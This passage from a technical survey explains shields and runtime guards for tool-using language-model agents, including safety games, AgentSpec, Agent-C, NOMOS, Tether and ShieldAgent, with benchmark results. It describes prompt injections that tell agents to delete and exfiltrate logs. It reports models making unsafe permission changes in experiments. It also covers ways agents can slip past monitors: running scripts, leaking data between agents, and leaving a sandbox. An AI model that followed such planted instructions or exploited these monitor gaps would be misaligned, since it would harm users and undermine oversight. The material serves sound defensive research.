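Each of these shields has one of the two strong properties and a weaker version of the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that stays within the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices in any single run could also have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, and it intervenes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. A δ-shield has neither of the weaker properties in general.

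### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield blocks more than safety requires. In the coin example, a shield could allow the fatal action after heads, block it after tails, and still keep every agent within the limit of 0.5. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

An environment can have many saturated shields. In the example, the designer can pick any number p between 0 and 1 and allow the agent to take the fatal action with probability at most p after heads and at most 1 − p after tails. The highest possible risk is then

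0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Each value of p gives a different saturated shield, and none of these shields allows everything that another one does, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take its risks. The limit also applies only to the run as a whole, judged from the start, so with p = 1, an agent that has landed in the heads state may take an action certain to be fatal.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. With duties, by contrast, the designer can always raise the limit on delay by one more step. A policy that exceeds a risk limit does so within some finite number of steps. A growing series of safe shields therefore cannot combine into an unsafe one, because some shield in the series would already allow all of those steps. The travel agent, however, breaks its duty only if it keeps making comparisons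 forever.

The general proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, and doesn't show how to compute a saturated shield. If no run can return to an earlier state, a program can find a saturated shield by solving a system of linear inequalities.

### Building a shield from past runs

For other environments, Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. Their *offline shield* starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then goes through a log of earlier runs and considers each choice together with the history that led to it. It permits the choice if the highest risk any agent could have under the enlarged shield is still at most ν, and otherwise leaves the shield unchanged.

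The finished shield depends on the order of the log. If the fatal action after heads comes first, the program allows it and must then reject the same action after tails. If the action after tails comes first, the program allows it there and rejects it after heads. On all choices in the log, the finished shield agrees with some saturated shield. For histories that never appeared in the log, it allows only the safest actions.

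An *online shield* needs no log. It updates its permissions after each episode, using the choices the agent proposed. It always blocks a risky choice the first time, but may allow it from the next episode on. Updating after every step would be unsafe, although it would spare the agent the wait. After heads, the shield could immediately permit the fatal action because it has not yet permitted anything after tails. If the coin instead showed tails, the shield could permit the fatal action there for the same reason. An agent that always proposes the fatal action would then be allowed to take it whichever way the coin landed.

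These shields have to remember the whole history, so a permission for one history doesn't carry over to another that leads to the same state. Heck and colleagues also build a *memoryless* version that bases permissions on the current state, regardless of history. It learns from fewer runs, but it can't allow a risk on the condition that the agent has been careful so far.

### How the shields performed

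Heck and colleagues tested the shields in a slippery corridor with a pit, in two drone delivery tasks and on a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe actions and a random agent. The table shows the results for the greedy agent with a risk limit of 20 percent. Each cell gives the risk of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield limits how much a choice may add to the risk, instead of comparing risks by their ratio.

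| Task | Risk without a shield | No risk allowed | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% | 12.5%; 73.5% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% | 15.5%; 92.4% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% | 5.4%; 23.9% |
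| Large drone task | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% | 0%; 16.0% |

The shield that allowed no risk blocked 98 percent of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor, although the agent was already within the limit. The offline shield blocked only about 3 percent. The additive δ-shield let the agent exceed the limit in the battery task and the small drone task. In the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online, offline and memoryless shields, but it offered no guarantee of this in advance.

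The gain depends on how much risk the designer accepts. With a risk limit of 10 percent, the offline shield allowed only 20 percent of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor, and with a limit of 5 percent it allowed no more than the shield that allows no risk.

The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing more than the zero-risk shield did. The optimistic shield often blocked too little. With it and a risk limit of 5 percent, the random agent in the corridor still had a risk of 73 percent, the same as without a shield.

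Memory usually helped, but not always. With the random agent in the small drone task and a limit of 20 percent, the offline shield allowed 72 percent of choices, the same as the shield without risk, while the memoryless shield allowed 81 percent. A random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, which may explain why permissions tied to histories helped so little.

In most of the tests with a 20 percent limit, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. The new shields took more time and memory than the simpler ones, but not prohibitively. In the small drone task, a single processor core handled about 2,700 decisions per second with the shield that allowed no risk, 1,600 with the offline shield and 700 with the online shield, including the time for the simulation. The online shield slows down in longer episodes because it has more history to process.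 In the same task, it handled 2,200 decisions per second in episodes of 10 steps and 300 in episodes of 200 steps. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory.

All these shields depend on the exact probabilities in the environment model, unlike a shield from a safety game. If the model's probability of a bad outcome is too low, the real risk may exceed the limit.

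## How can a language model be a player in the game?

A safety game needs no probabilities for the environment or the agent. This is useful with language models, because no designer can list how likely a model is to propose each tool call after every possible conversation, and the list would be out of date once a new model was installed. The designer can instead treat the model as a player that may propose any tool call.

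### Three parties

With a tool-using agent, each turn of the game has three steps:

1. The language model reads the transcript of the run so far and proposes a call p.
2. The shield executes p, executes another call instead, or refuses.
3. The tool, together with the outside world behind it, returns a result o.

The next game state δ(g, a, o) depends on the current state g, the executed call a and the result o. A refusal counts as the action "do nothing". The refused proposal enters the transcript, where the model can read it, but does not affect the game state.

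For the travel agent in MENTOR, Anand and colleagues draw the game as a graph with two kinds of vertices. At an agent vertex, the model picks a call, such as a distance check. At an environment vertex, the outside world determines the result, such as whether the distance is below 500 km.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) defines the agent as any rule that chooses the next call from the transcript so far. The rule may change over time and use randomness. This definition covers both a helpful model and one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a file (prompt injection). *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) also separates the model from the software around it. It describes the software as a deterministic machine that sends prompts and processes replies, and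 its results hold for any model.

### Why the proposer makes no difference

Let F be the set of safe states. Since the agent's side moves first here, the winning region W is the largest subset of F in which every state g has at least one call a with

δ(g, a, o) ∈ W for every possible result o.

Let Safe(g) be the set of these calls. If the shield may replace any proposal with a call of its own, it can keep the game safe when it starts from exactly the states in W, whether the model is helpful or hostile.

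The proof starts from a state g in W, where a hostile model proposes a call p. If p is in Safe(g), the shield executes it. Otherwise the shield executes a call from Safe(g) instead, which is possible because Safe(g) is never empty. By the same induction as for other shields, the game stays in W forever, whatever the model proposes.

Even a model that helps as much as it can cannot make a state outside W winning. The model and the shield together still execute only one call per turn, so they have no more options than the system in the ordinary two-player game, and the environment can force a violation against any such system from a state outside W. The set of winning states is therefore the same whether the model is helpful or hostile.

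Most shields for language models refuse calls instead of replacing them, so the proof also needs refusals to be safe. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, treats a blocked call as a step with no outside effect. Such a step cannot break a safety rule, so a gate that blocks exactly the calls that would break one is safe whatever calls the model proposes. Ray notes that this idealisation leaves out some effects of blocking, such as delays.

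If the world keeps changing while the shield refuses actions, the outcome can depend on which model proposes them. Suppose a payment goes out at noon unless someone cancels it, and the rules forbid the payment. A shield that can cancel the payment itself wins with any model, but one that can only refuse actions wins only if the model proposes the cancellation. To be safe with every model, a refusing shield must keep to a smaller region, containing only the states where doing nothing forever is safe. It must therefore stop the agent from scheduling such a payment.

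The proof holds for every sequence of proposals, so it also covers models that change their behaviour after a refusal, and we don't need to know how they change. Ray measured such changes by running an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate, using small language models to judge the calls. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With another, the numbers were 29 and 22. Estimating a gate's safety from runs without it therefore requires knowing how the model reacts to being blocked.

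### One shield, seven agents

A similar argument works when the environment model has probabilities. Baheri and Wei compute the highest risk that any agent behind a given shield could have. Let V₀(s) be 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a safe state where the episode is still running, the highest risk within k steps is

V_k(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the calls a that the shield permits in s. The maximum amounts to assuming that the agent makes the most dangerous permitted call at every step. Baheri and Wei prove that no agent can exceed this risk, even if it remembers the whole transcript and chooses at random.

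Baheri and Wei tested one shield with seven agents in a simulated file system. The task was to change a file in a protected production directory after obtaining confirmation. An agent could do harm in two ways. It could give itself write access to that directory before the confirmation and then write or delete, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send data out. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Baheri and Wei built the shield from the logs of a scripted agent and did not adjust it for the other six, which used Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes. The table shows four of the seven agents. The intervention rate is the number of blocked proposals per 100 executed calls.

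| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm. Without the shield, the largest model in the table caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of 39 cases. The shield blocked the 39 deletions specified in the planted instruction. The middle model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this call, the model often then asked for confirmation, which raised its success rate.

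The designer can swap one language model for another without recomputing the shield as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same. Baheri and Wei also have to assume that a tool's response doesn't depend on which model made the call. A safety game doesn't need this assumption, because the environment player may choose any result the environment model allows.

### What the shield doesn't have to predict

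The alternative would be to analyse the agent and predict whether it will ever do something dangerous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do this for all agents. It constructs an agent that runs a harmless program on some input and, if that program halts, runs a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every input. The paper also shows that any predictor that always reaches a verdict is wrong about some agent, because an agent can run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

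Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question decidable. But Franco and Gershenson show that it is still PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows a similar contrast for the networks themselves. Whether a text-classifying transformer accepts any input is undecidable for classes of transformers that theorists commonly study, but decidable if the input length is limited or the network calculates with fixed-width numbers.

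A shield avoids the prediction problem because it can wait until the agent requests the dangerous program and then refuse, but it has to recognise the request. Franco and Gershenson prove that recognising it is impossible in general if "dangerous" means "computes the same thing as a certain program". Infinitely many programs compute the same thing, and no algorithm can block all of them without also blocking programs that compute something else. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes an interpreter, since the agent can pass the dangerous program to it as data.

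The rules in a safety game should refer to things a shield can read from a call and its result, such as the tool, the recipient or the amount. If a tool runs scripts, the designer can assume every script does the worst its permissions allow. This assumption is safe, but it makes the shield block many harmless scripts. The designer can also shield the individual operations the script carries out.

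### From a transcript to a game state

A transcript can keep growing, but a finite game needs a finite number of states. Baheri and Wei therefore reduce the transcript to a short list of *predicates*, facts that are either true or false. The file system has four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, has write access, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. These have at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations, however long the transcript is. The game's actions or states must also reflect any call argument that matters for safety. For example, deleting a file in the production directory and deleting one elsewhere must either count as different actions or start from different states.

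Let φ(h) be the state that the predicates assign to a transcript h, and let Post(s, a) be the set of states that the environment model allows after call a in state s. The reduction is correct for a safety game if φ(h) shows whether a rule has been broken and if, for every transcript h, call a and real result o,

φ(h, a, o) ∈ Post(φ(h), a).

By induction, the real run then always matches a run of the game. If the shield keeps the game in W, the real run is safe too.

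Anand and colleagues derive the states from the rules. Each vertex in their graph represents the requirements that the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start of the travel task, the agent must not book before checking the distance, and it must eventually book. After a check that returns 700 km, the agent may book a train or a flight, and it must still book eventually. After a check that returns 300 km, it may book only a train. Once the tool has confirmed a booking, the agent has met the booking requirement and may end the task. Two transcripts lead to the same vertex if they leave the same requirements open, even if their wording and length differ.

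If the designer leaves out a relevant fact, the shield cannot distinguish situations that require different decisions. Anand and colleagues record each distance check together with its route. Without the route, the shield would be unsafe, because a check for Toronto–Chicago would also permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, whose distance nobody has checked. It would also be too strict, because one short route would rule out flights on every other route.

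The shield's behavior depends on how the designer models the merged situations. Suppose the file-system shield doesn't record confirmation. If the environment model includes the harm that can follow without confirmation, the shield always blocks write access to the production directory, and the agent can never finish its task. If the model assumes that confirmation has been given, the shield allows the harm when it hasn't. A designer can find missing predicates by checking logs, but can't prove from the logs that the list of predicates is complete.

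Some of the facts a shield must track are numbers. Ray describes an assistant that may transfer at most a fixed sum per day to each recipient. The shield may need a new counter for every recipient, and the number of recipients has no limit. But the rule applies to each recipient separately, and the counters never have to go beyond the cap. A program can therefore analyse the rule by tracking a single recipient with a finite number of counter values.

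### Systems with unknown partners

*Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) distinguishes closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state, from open systems, whose behaviour also depends on an environment. An open system is correct only if it obeys its rules in every possible environment. In these terms, a finished shield and its tools form an open system, and the language model is part of its environment.

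A single check can show that an LTL rule holds in every environment, whereas checking each environment separately would be impossible. Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* illustrates this with a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to an endless line of people, some of whom like both and others only one. The *maximal environment* allows every choice at every moment, so any actual line of people produces only some of its possible runs. Because an LTL rule has to hold in every run, a rule that holds in the maximal environment also holds for every line of people. For a shield, the maximal environment includes a model that might propose any call at any time.

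This shortcut doesn't work for rules that require something to remain possible. "The machine can always eventually serve ham" is true in the maximal environment but false if no customer likes ham. Kupferman and colleagues prove that checking such rules against all environments is much harder, and can take exponential time for rules written in CTL, a common logic for expressing them. "The agent can still complete its task" is a rule of this kind. A particular model may never book the flight, even if the shield leaves it a way to do so.

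*Assume-guarantee reasoning* deals with this by splitting a specification into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the system must provide whenever the assumption holds. In the sandwich example, the designer may know that the machine stands in a vegetarian village. Kupferman and Vardi note that module checking is the special case in which the assumption is "true". A shield's safety guarantee depends on the assumption that the results of tool calls fit the environment model, but it needs no assumption about the language model.

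### Progress needs a model that makes useful calls

Duties require more assumptions. The agent will fulfil a duty if the shield always leaves a safe way to do so, the model keeps proposing useful calls until one succeeds, and the tools eventually let one succeed. If the model never tries to book, or the airline never has a seat, the trip remains unbooked even though the agent has broken no safety rule.

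*Soteria* (2026) calls a run *conformant* if it obeys all specifications and every tool call meets its preconditions, and *useful* if it leaves the environment in the state the user wanted. A run can be conformant without being useful. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, when set to always pick its most likely reply, began every episode with a forbidden change of permissions. Every episode ended in a safe stop with the task unfinished.

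*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines a contract as *active* as long as neither side has permanently broken it, even while a duty is open. The shield in MENTOR reminds the model of an open duty and blocks it from ending the task until the duty is met or the number of calls reaches a preset limit. Neither measure guarantees that the model will make the right call.

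Like Schneider's monitors, a gate that only allows or blocks calls can't enforce duties. For example, Ray shows that the gate can't ensure a confirmation follows every payment without also blocking payments the agent would have confirmed.

A shield that can make calls itself could enforce some duties with any model, by ignoring the model's proposals and playing its own winning strategy. For instance, it could book a flight after ten comparisons. But the rules may allow many flights without specifying which one suits the traveller. The designer then has to leave the choice to the model and accept the assumption about progress.

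### What lies outside the game

The safety guarantee covers only what the game represents. MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for tasks that require human interaction. Franco and Gershenson compare a chatbot's reader to an interpreter, because the reader can carry out a harmful plan that the chatbot writes. A designer can make sending a message a tool call so that the shield can check the recipient. But a rule such as "do not send personal data to strangers" also depends on what the text means, and Ray notes that only a fallible judge can decide that.

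The game may also describe the world too narrowly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that is within budget according to the records, although the service may have charged additional fees. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core has properties proved in the proof assistant Lean. The monitor checks that a required approval exists and allows the agent to use it up, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right to approve.

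Finally, an agent may act without going through the shield. If it writes a script and runs it, a shield for tool calls checks the call that starts the script but not what the script does. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file and network operations that cross its boundary. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all produce the same kinds of operations at that boundary. The checks add about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per network request. Hempel and colleagues still have to assume that the agent has no other way out of the machine.

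Several agents can together break a rule that each obeys on its own. Suppose no message may leave the company after an agent has read a confidential file. One agent reads the file and passes its contents to a second agent, which sends them out. If each agent has its own shield, neither shield detects a violation, because the first agent sends nothing outside and the second never opens the file. To prevent this, the designer needs a single game that tracks both agents' calls.

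## When does a tool-using agent need more than a list of rules?

Most guards for tool-using agents check each proposed call against a list of rules rather than solving a game. The rules may concern the call itself, the calls before it or the origin of the data the call uses. Such a guard is easier to build than a shield because it needs no model of how the environment may respond. It is also often sufficient, since an agent can usually drop a call that fails a check. A list of rules fails when a permitted call leaves the agent in a position where every remaining option breaks a rule.

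### Rules that react to a single event

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and an enforcement. This one guards bank transfers:

```
trigger   Transfer
check     !is_to_family_member
enforce   user_inspection
```

If the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, AgentSpec pauses and asks the user. A rule can also react to a change in the environment, such as a pedestrian coming into view, or to the end of the task. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the language model about the violation so that it plans again. The checks are ordinary program functions that can read the whole run so far, but AgentSpec's rule language has no operators such as "before" or "until", so a programmer has to code any dependence on earlier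 steps by hand.

In one test of AgentSpec, a household robot was told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. A rule on "pour" stopped the robot because laptops are not on the list of things that may get wet. The rule took effect only at the last step, but that was early enough, since a full mug does no harm. AgentSpec reduced the share of hazardous tasks the robot carried out to zero in all ten categories, from between 0 and 79 percent without it. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. AgentSpec also intercepted over 90 percent of a coding agent's unsafe programs and kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight test scenarios.

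Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the risk descriptions in the test data, so the results are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well it handles unforeseen dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 percent of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system with operators for the order of tool calls. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in sequence. In an online shop, for example, one rule lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order. Agent-C can query the shop's database to check ownership. DynaGuard,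 another guard, is a language model that judges whether each call follows the policy. In a test with DynaGuard and without Agent-C, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent disclosed the order details without identifying the customer.

Agent-C translates the run so far, the proposed call and the rules into one logical formula. It passes this to a solver, a program that checks whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. If one does, at least one continuation of the run obeys the rules, and the call goes through. Otherwise the language model must generate another call, and after a limited number of attempts it receives an error message.

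Kamath and colleagues compared the guards on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. These results are for the open model Qwen3-32B. A task counts as solved only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

| Guard | Shop: rules obeyed | Shop: tasks solved | Airline: rules obeyed | Airline: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
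| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

All runs with Agent-C obeyed the rules because it never executes a call that its rules exclude. The share of solved tasks was less predictable, and AgentSpec solved slightly more of the airline tasks. Stronger models had less room to improve. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that obeyed the rules from 77.4 to 100 percent and the share of solved tasks from 71.8 to 75.2 percent.

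### Rules compiled from a policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract rules from a written policy, but no language model helps decide which calls to block during a run. A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while some condition holds, and a *precondition* rule blocks it until a condition holds. The gate that applies these rules takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot unlock a call by claiming that the user has agreed to it. Each confirmation covers a single change, so retrying after a failure requires a new confirmation.

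Rules from a language model can be unusable. The model turned a sentence requiring the agent to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user. NOMOS detects such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline policy because of structural defects, and 10 rules remained after it merged duplicates. For the shop policy, it found 7 defective rules among 53 and kept 5 rules in total.

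These checks test each rule separately for deadlocks. If tool A requires an earlier call to tool B, and B requires an earlier call to A, both rules pass even though the agent can never use either tool. Yu and colleagues built a file with two such rules, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem. A game could reveal the conflict in advance if it required the agent to complete a task that needs these tools, because the starting state would then lie outside the winning region.

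On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. With the gate, the share of database-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop agent. The airline agent also made fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353. Still, the share of its runs that solved the task without any violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. The shop agent's share rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent, but this gain nearly disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes. In simulated banking tasks with planted instructions, the gate cut the attackers' success rate from 46.5 percent to zero, while success on tasks without attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent.

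### Rules about where data goes

The same command can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

To do this, it gives every file a label, here "public" or "sensitive". Copying a file copies its label. When the agent reads a sensitive file, its working memory also gets the label "sensitive", and so does everything it writes from then on. A single rule that allows only public files to be uploaded is therefore enough, however many temporary files the data passes through.

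Tether runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system rather than predicting its effects from its text. It records the file operations and holds back network requests. The changes take effect only if the policy permits all of them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them. The rule can cause false alarms, but it avoids missing flows between the files Tether tracks. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in the proof assistant Lean, so a designer can prove, for instance, that a policy rules out network access after the agent has read a sensitive file.

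On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 percent of harmless runs on one and 5.0 percent on the other. Its scope leaves out actions that pass through databases or background processes, which Tether can only block as a whole. It also leaves out attacks that violate no rule about files, privileges or data flow.

### A language model in the decision

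ShieldAgent, from Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, also works with rules from policy documents, and it even writes them in LTL. But during the run, a language model plans how to check an action and uses tools to decide which of the conditions in the rules hold. The rules also have weights, which ShieldAgent learns from data, because some extracted rules may be inaccurate. The probability of taking or not taking the action, given these conditions, is proportional to

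exp(sum of the weights of all satisfied rules).

ShieldAgent allows the action if the probability of taking it minus the probability of not taking it is at least a threshold ε.

Suppose the only relevant rule has weight 2 and requires the user's confirmation before a deletion. Without confirmation, deleting breaks the rule and not deleting satisfies it. Deleting then has probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and not deleting has probability 0.88, so the difference is −0.76. With a threshold of −0.5, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the language model wrongly marks the deletion as confirmed, both options satisfy the rule, the difference is zero, and the deletion goes through.

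On a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from attacks on web agents, ShieldAgent found 90.1 percent of the rule violations, with a false-positive rate of 4.8 percent. It outperformed the best earlier guard by 11.3 percent.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, object that guards of this kind make an agent more reliable but guarantee nothing, and a persistent attacker may need only one success. But a fixed rule depends on facts that someone has to supply. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and emails a colleague that the reason is treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. A rule against sending private data prevents this only if the appointment is labelled "private". Doshi and colleagues therefore propose requiring tools to attach such labels to the data they return.

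### A trap made of sensible rules

Suppose an agent has 100 in its account, and a seller quotes a price p for an item. The agent can reserve the item or decline. After a reservation, the seller may raise the price by up to 20 and may also declare the reservation non-refundable. Three rules apply:

- The agent must never pay more than its balance.
- It must never cancel a non-refundable reservation.
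- The next call after a reservation must be a payment or a cancellation.

All three are safety properties, so we can use the backward search for safety games. Let q be the final price after the seller's answer. If the reservation is refundable, the agent can cancel, so the state is winning at any price. If it is non-refundable, the agent has to pay, so the state is winning only if q ≤ 100. The first round of the search removes the non-refundable states with q > 100.

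The state in which the agent has only a quote stays in the winning region at every price, because the agent can decline. Reserving, however, is safe only if every possible answer from the seller leads to a winning state. The worst answer is a non-refundable reservation at p + 20, so the shield allows a reservation only if

p + 20 ≤ 100, which means p ≤ 80.

| Quoted price | Worst answer from the seller | Permitted next call | May the agent reserve? |
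|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90, non-refundable | pay | yes |
| 80 | 100, non-refundable | pay | yes |
| 81 | 101, non-refundable | none | no |
| 100 | 120, non-refundable | none | no |

A list of rules might instead allow the agent to reserve an item if its price is at most the balance, which permits reservations at quotes up to 100. Suppose the agent reserves at 90 and the seller answers with a non-refundable price of 110. The guard correctly blocks both the payment and the cancellation, so the agent breaks the third rule. The mistake was making the reservation, even though it passed every check.

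The solver in Agent-C would not prevent this either. After a quote of 90, the agent can still obey all the rules if the seller keeps the price and the agent pays. The solver checks only whether *some* answer from the seller leaves the agent a permitted call, whereas the game requires that *every* answer does. The game in MENTOR also accounts for every possible result, and its shield blocks tools that violate a requirement "immediately or later unavoidably", in the words of Anand and colleagues. But MENTOR checks arguments such as prices separately, so its designer would have to add the link between quotes and final prices to the game.

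A designer who notices the trap can add the limit of 80 to the list. The guard then doesn't have to solve a game, but the designer has solved one by hand and must do so again whenever the situation changes. For example, if the agent may reserve two items before either seller answers, the two prices can rise by 40 in total. The quotes must then add up to at most 60, so a limit of 80 on each item is no longer enough.

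### Estimating the danger from past runs

Some of the researchers behind AgentSpec have criticised such rules for reacting too late. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the robot needs two minutes to get back, it has to turn around after eight, before it has broken the rule.

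ProbGuard is a monitor that learns from recorded runs how often one situation leads to another. It then estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and preserved 80 percent of the original task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but completed fewer tasks. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance, without false alarms.

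This method does not have to assume the worst case, so it can allow a reservation at 90 if sellers rarely raise their prices. But it offers no guarantee if a seller does raise the price. The recorded frequencies also depend on the agent's behaviour as well as the environment's, so a designer who replaces the language model may need to record new runs.

### When lookahead adds nothing

Lookahead makes no difference to safety if the agent always has a harmless way out. Let F be the set of states in which no rule has been broken, and suppose that doing nothing is always safe:

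δ(g, do nothing, o) ∈ F for every state g in F and every result o.

The first round of the backward search then removes no state, so the winning region W is F itself. The shield blocks only calls that could immediately break a rule, and a guard that checks one call at a time can do the same. The way out can be inaction or a call that is always available, such as handing the conversation to a human.

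Needing a record of past events doesn't by itself require a shield to intervene early. Tether has to track where the data in a file came from, but it can wait to intervene until the agent tries to upload the file, because not uploading is always safe. Likewise, Agent-C can wait until the agent tries to open an order.

The reservation is different because it commits the agent to a further call whose conditions the seller controls. If the seller could not raise the price, "price at most balance" would be the right rule. If the agent could always cancel, it would be safe to reserve at any price. If an unpaid reservation lapsed, the agent could safely do nothing. A list of simple rules would be enough in each of these cases. The scheduled noon payment and the unattended stove also need lookahead, because the world keeps changing while the agent does nothing.

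Enforcing a duty requires lookahead even when inaction is safe. Suppose a coding agent under Tether has to write a report and upload it. If it first reads the confidential inventory, which no rule forbids, everything it writes afterwards counts as sensitive. No data leaks, but the agent can no longer upload the report. The environment doesn't affect the outcome here, so it would be enough to check whether some sequence of further actions still completes the task.

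### How common are such cases?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied which requirements simple checks can enforce. They narrowed 553 search results to 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. These two groups make up 85 percent of the benchmarks. Only seven benchmarks stated rules concrete enough to verify, and the other five gave too little information to classify. A designer needs concrete rules to build either a list of checks or a safety game.

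Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no policy, so they had language models generate one. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the requirements, or 74 percent. Simple methods were enough for 88 of these, mostly checking a tool call's arguments before it runs, such as whether a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. The other five, all for the medical assistant, needed rules about order or data flow. Code could not enforce rules about tone, invented information or matters of judgement, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

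These figures suggest that most written requirements need only simple checks, but they don't show how often lookahead matters. Hong and colleagues classified each requirement separately, but several rules can create a trap together. In the reservation game, the rules against overpaying and against cancelling would both count as simple checks. Still, many of the requirements they quote only forbid a tool call or set a condition for it, and an agent can obey such rules by not acting.

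Traps can also arise in ordinary office work. Doshi and colleagues require their calendar agent to email every attendee immediately after changing an event. They also suggest that the user might have to confirm emails to people outside the company. If the agent moves a meeting with an outside guest and the user then refuses to confirm the email, the agent has to break one of the two rules. A shield that looks ahead would make the agent get confirmation before moving the meeting.

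### Do simple checks cost the agent success?

Hong and colleagues also ran the three agents with and without checks for the enforceable requirements. The agents had the full policy in their instructions in both cases. The checks made violations of these requirements impossible.

| Agent and model | Runs with violations, without checks | Tasks solved without checks | Tasks solved with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
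| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

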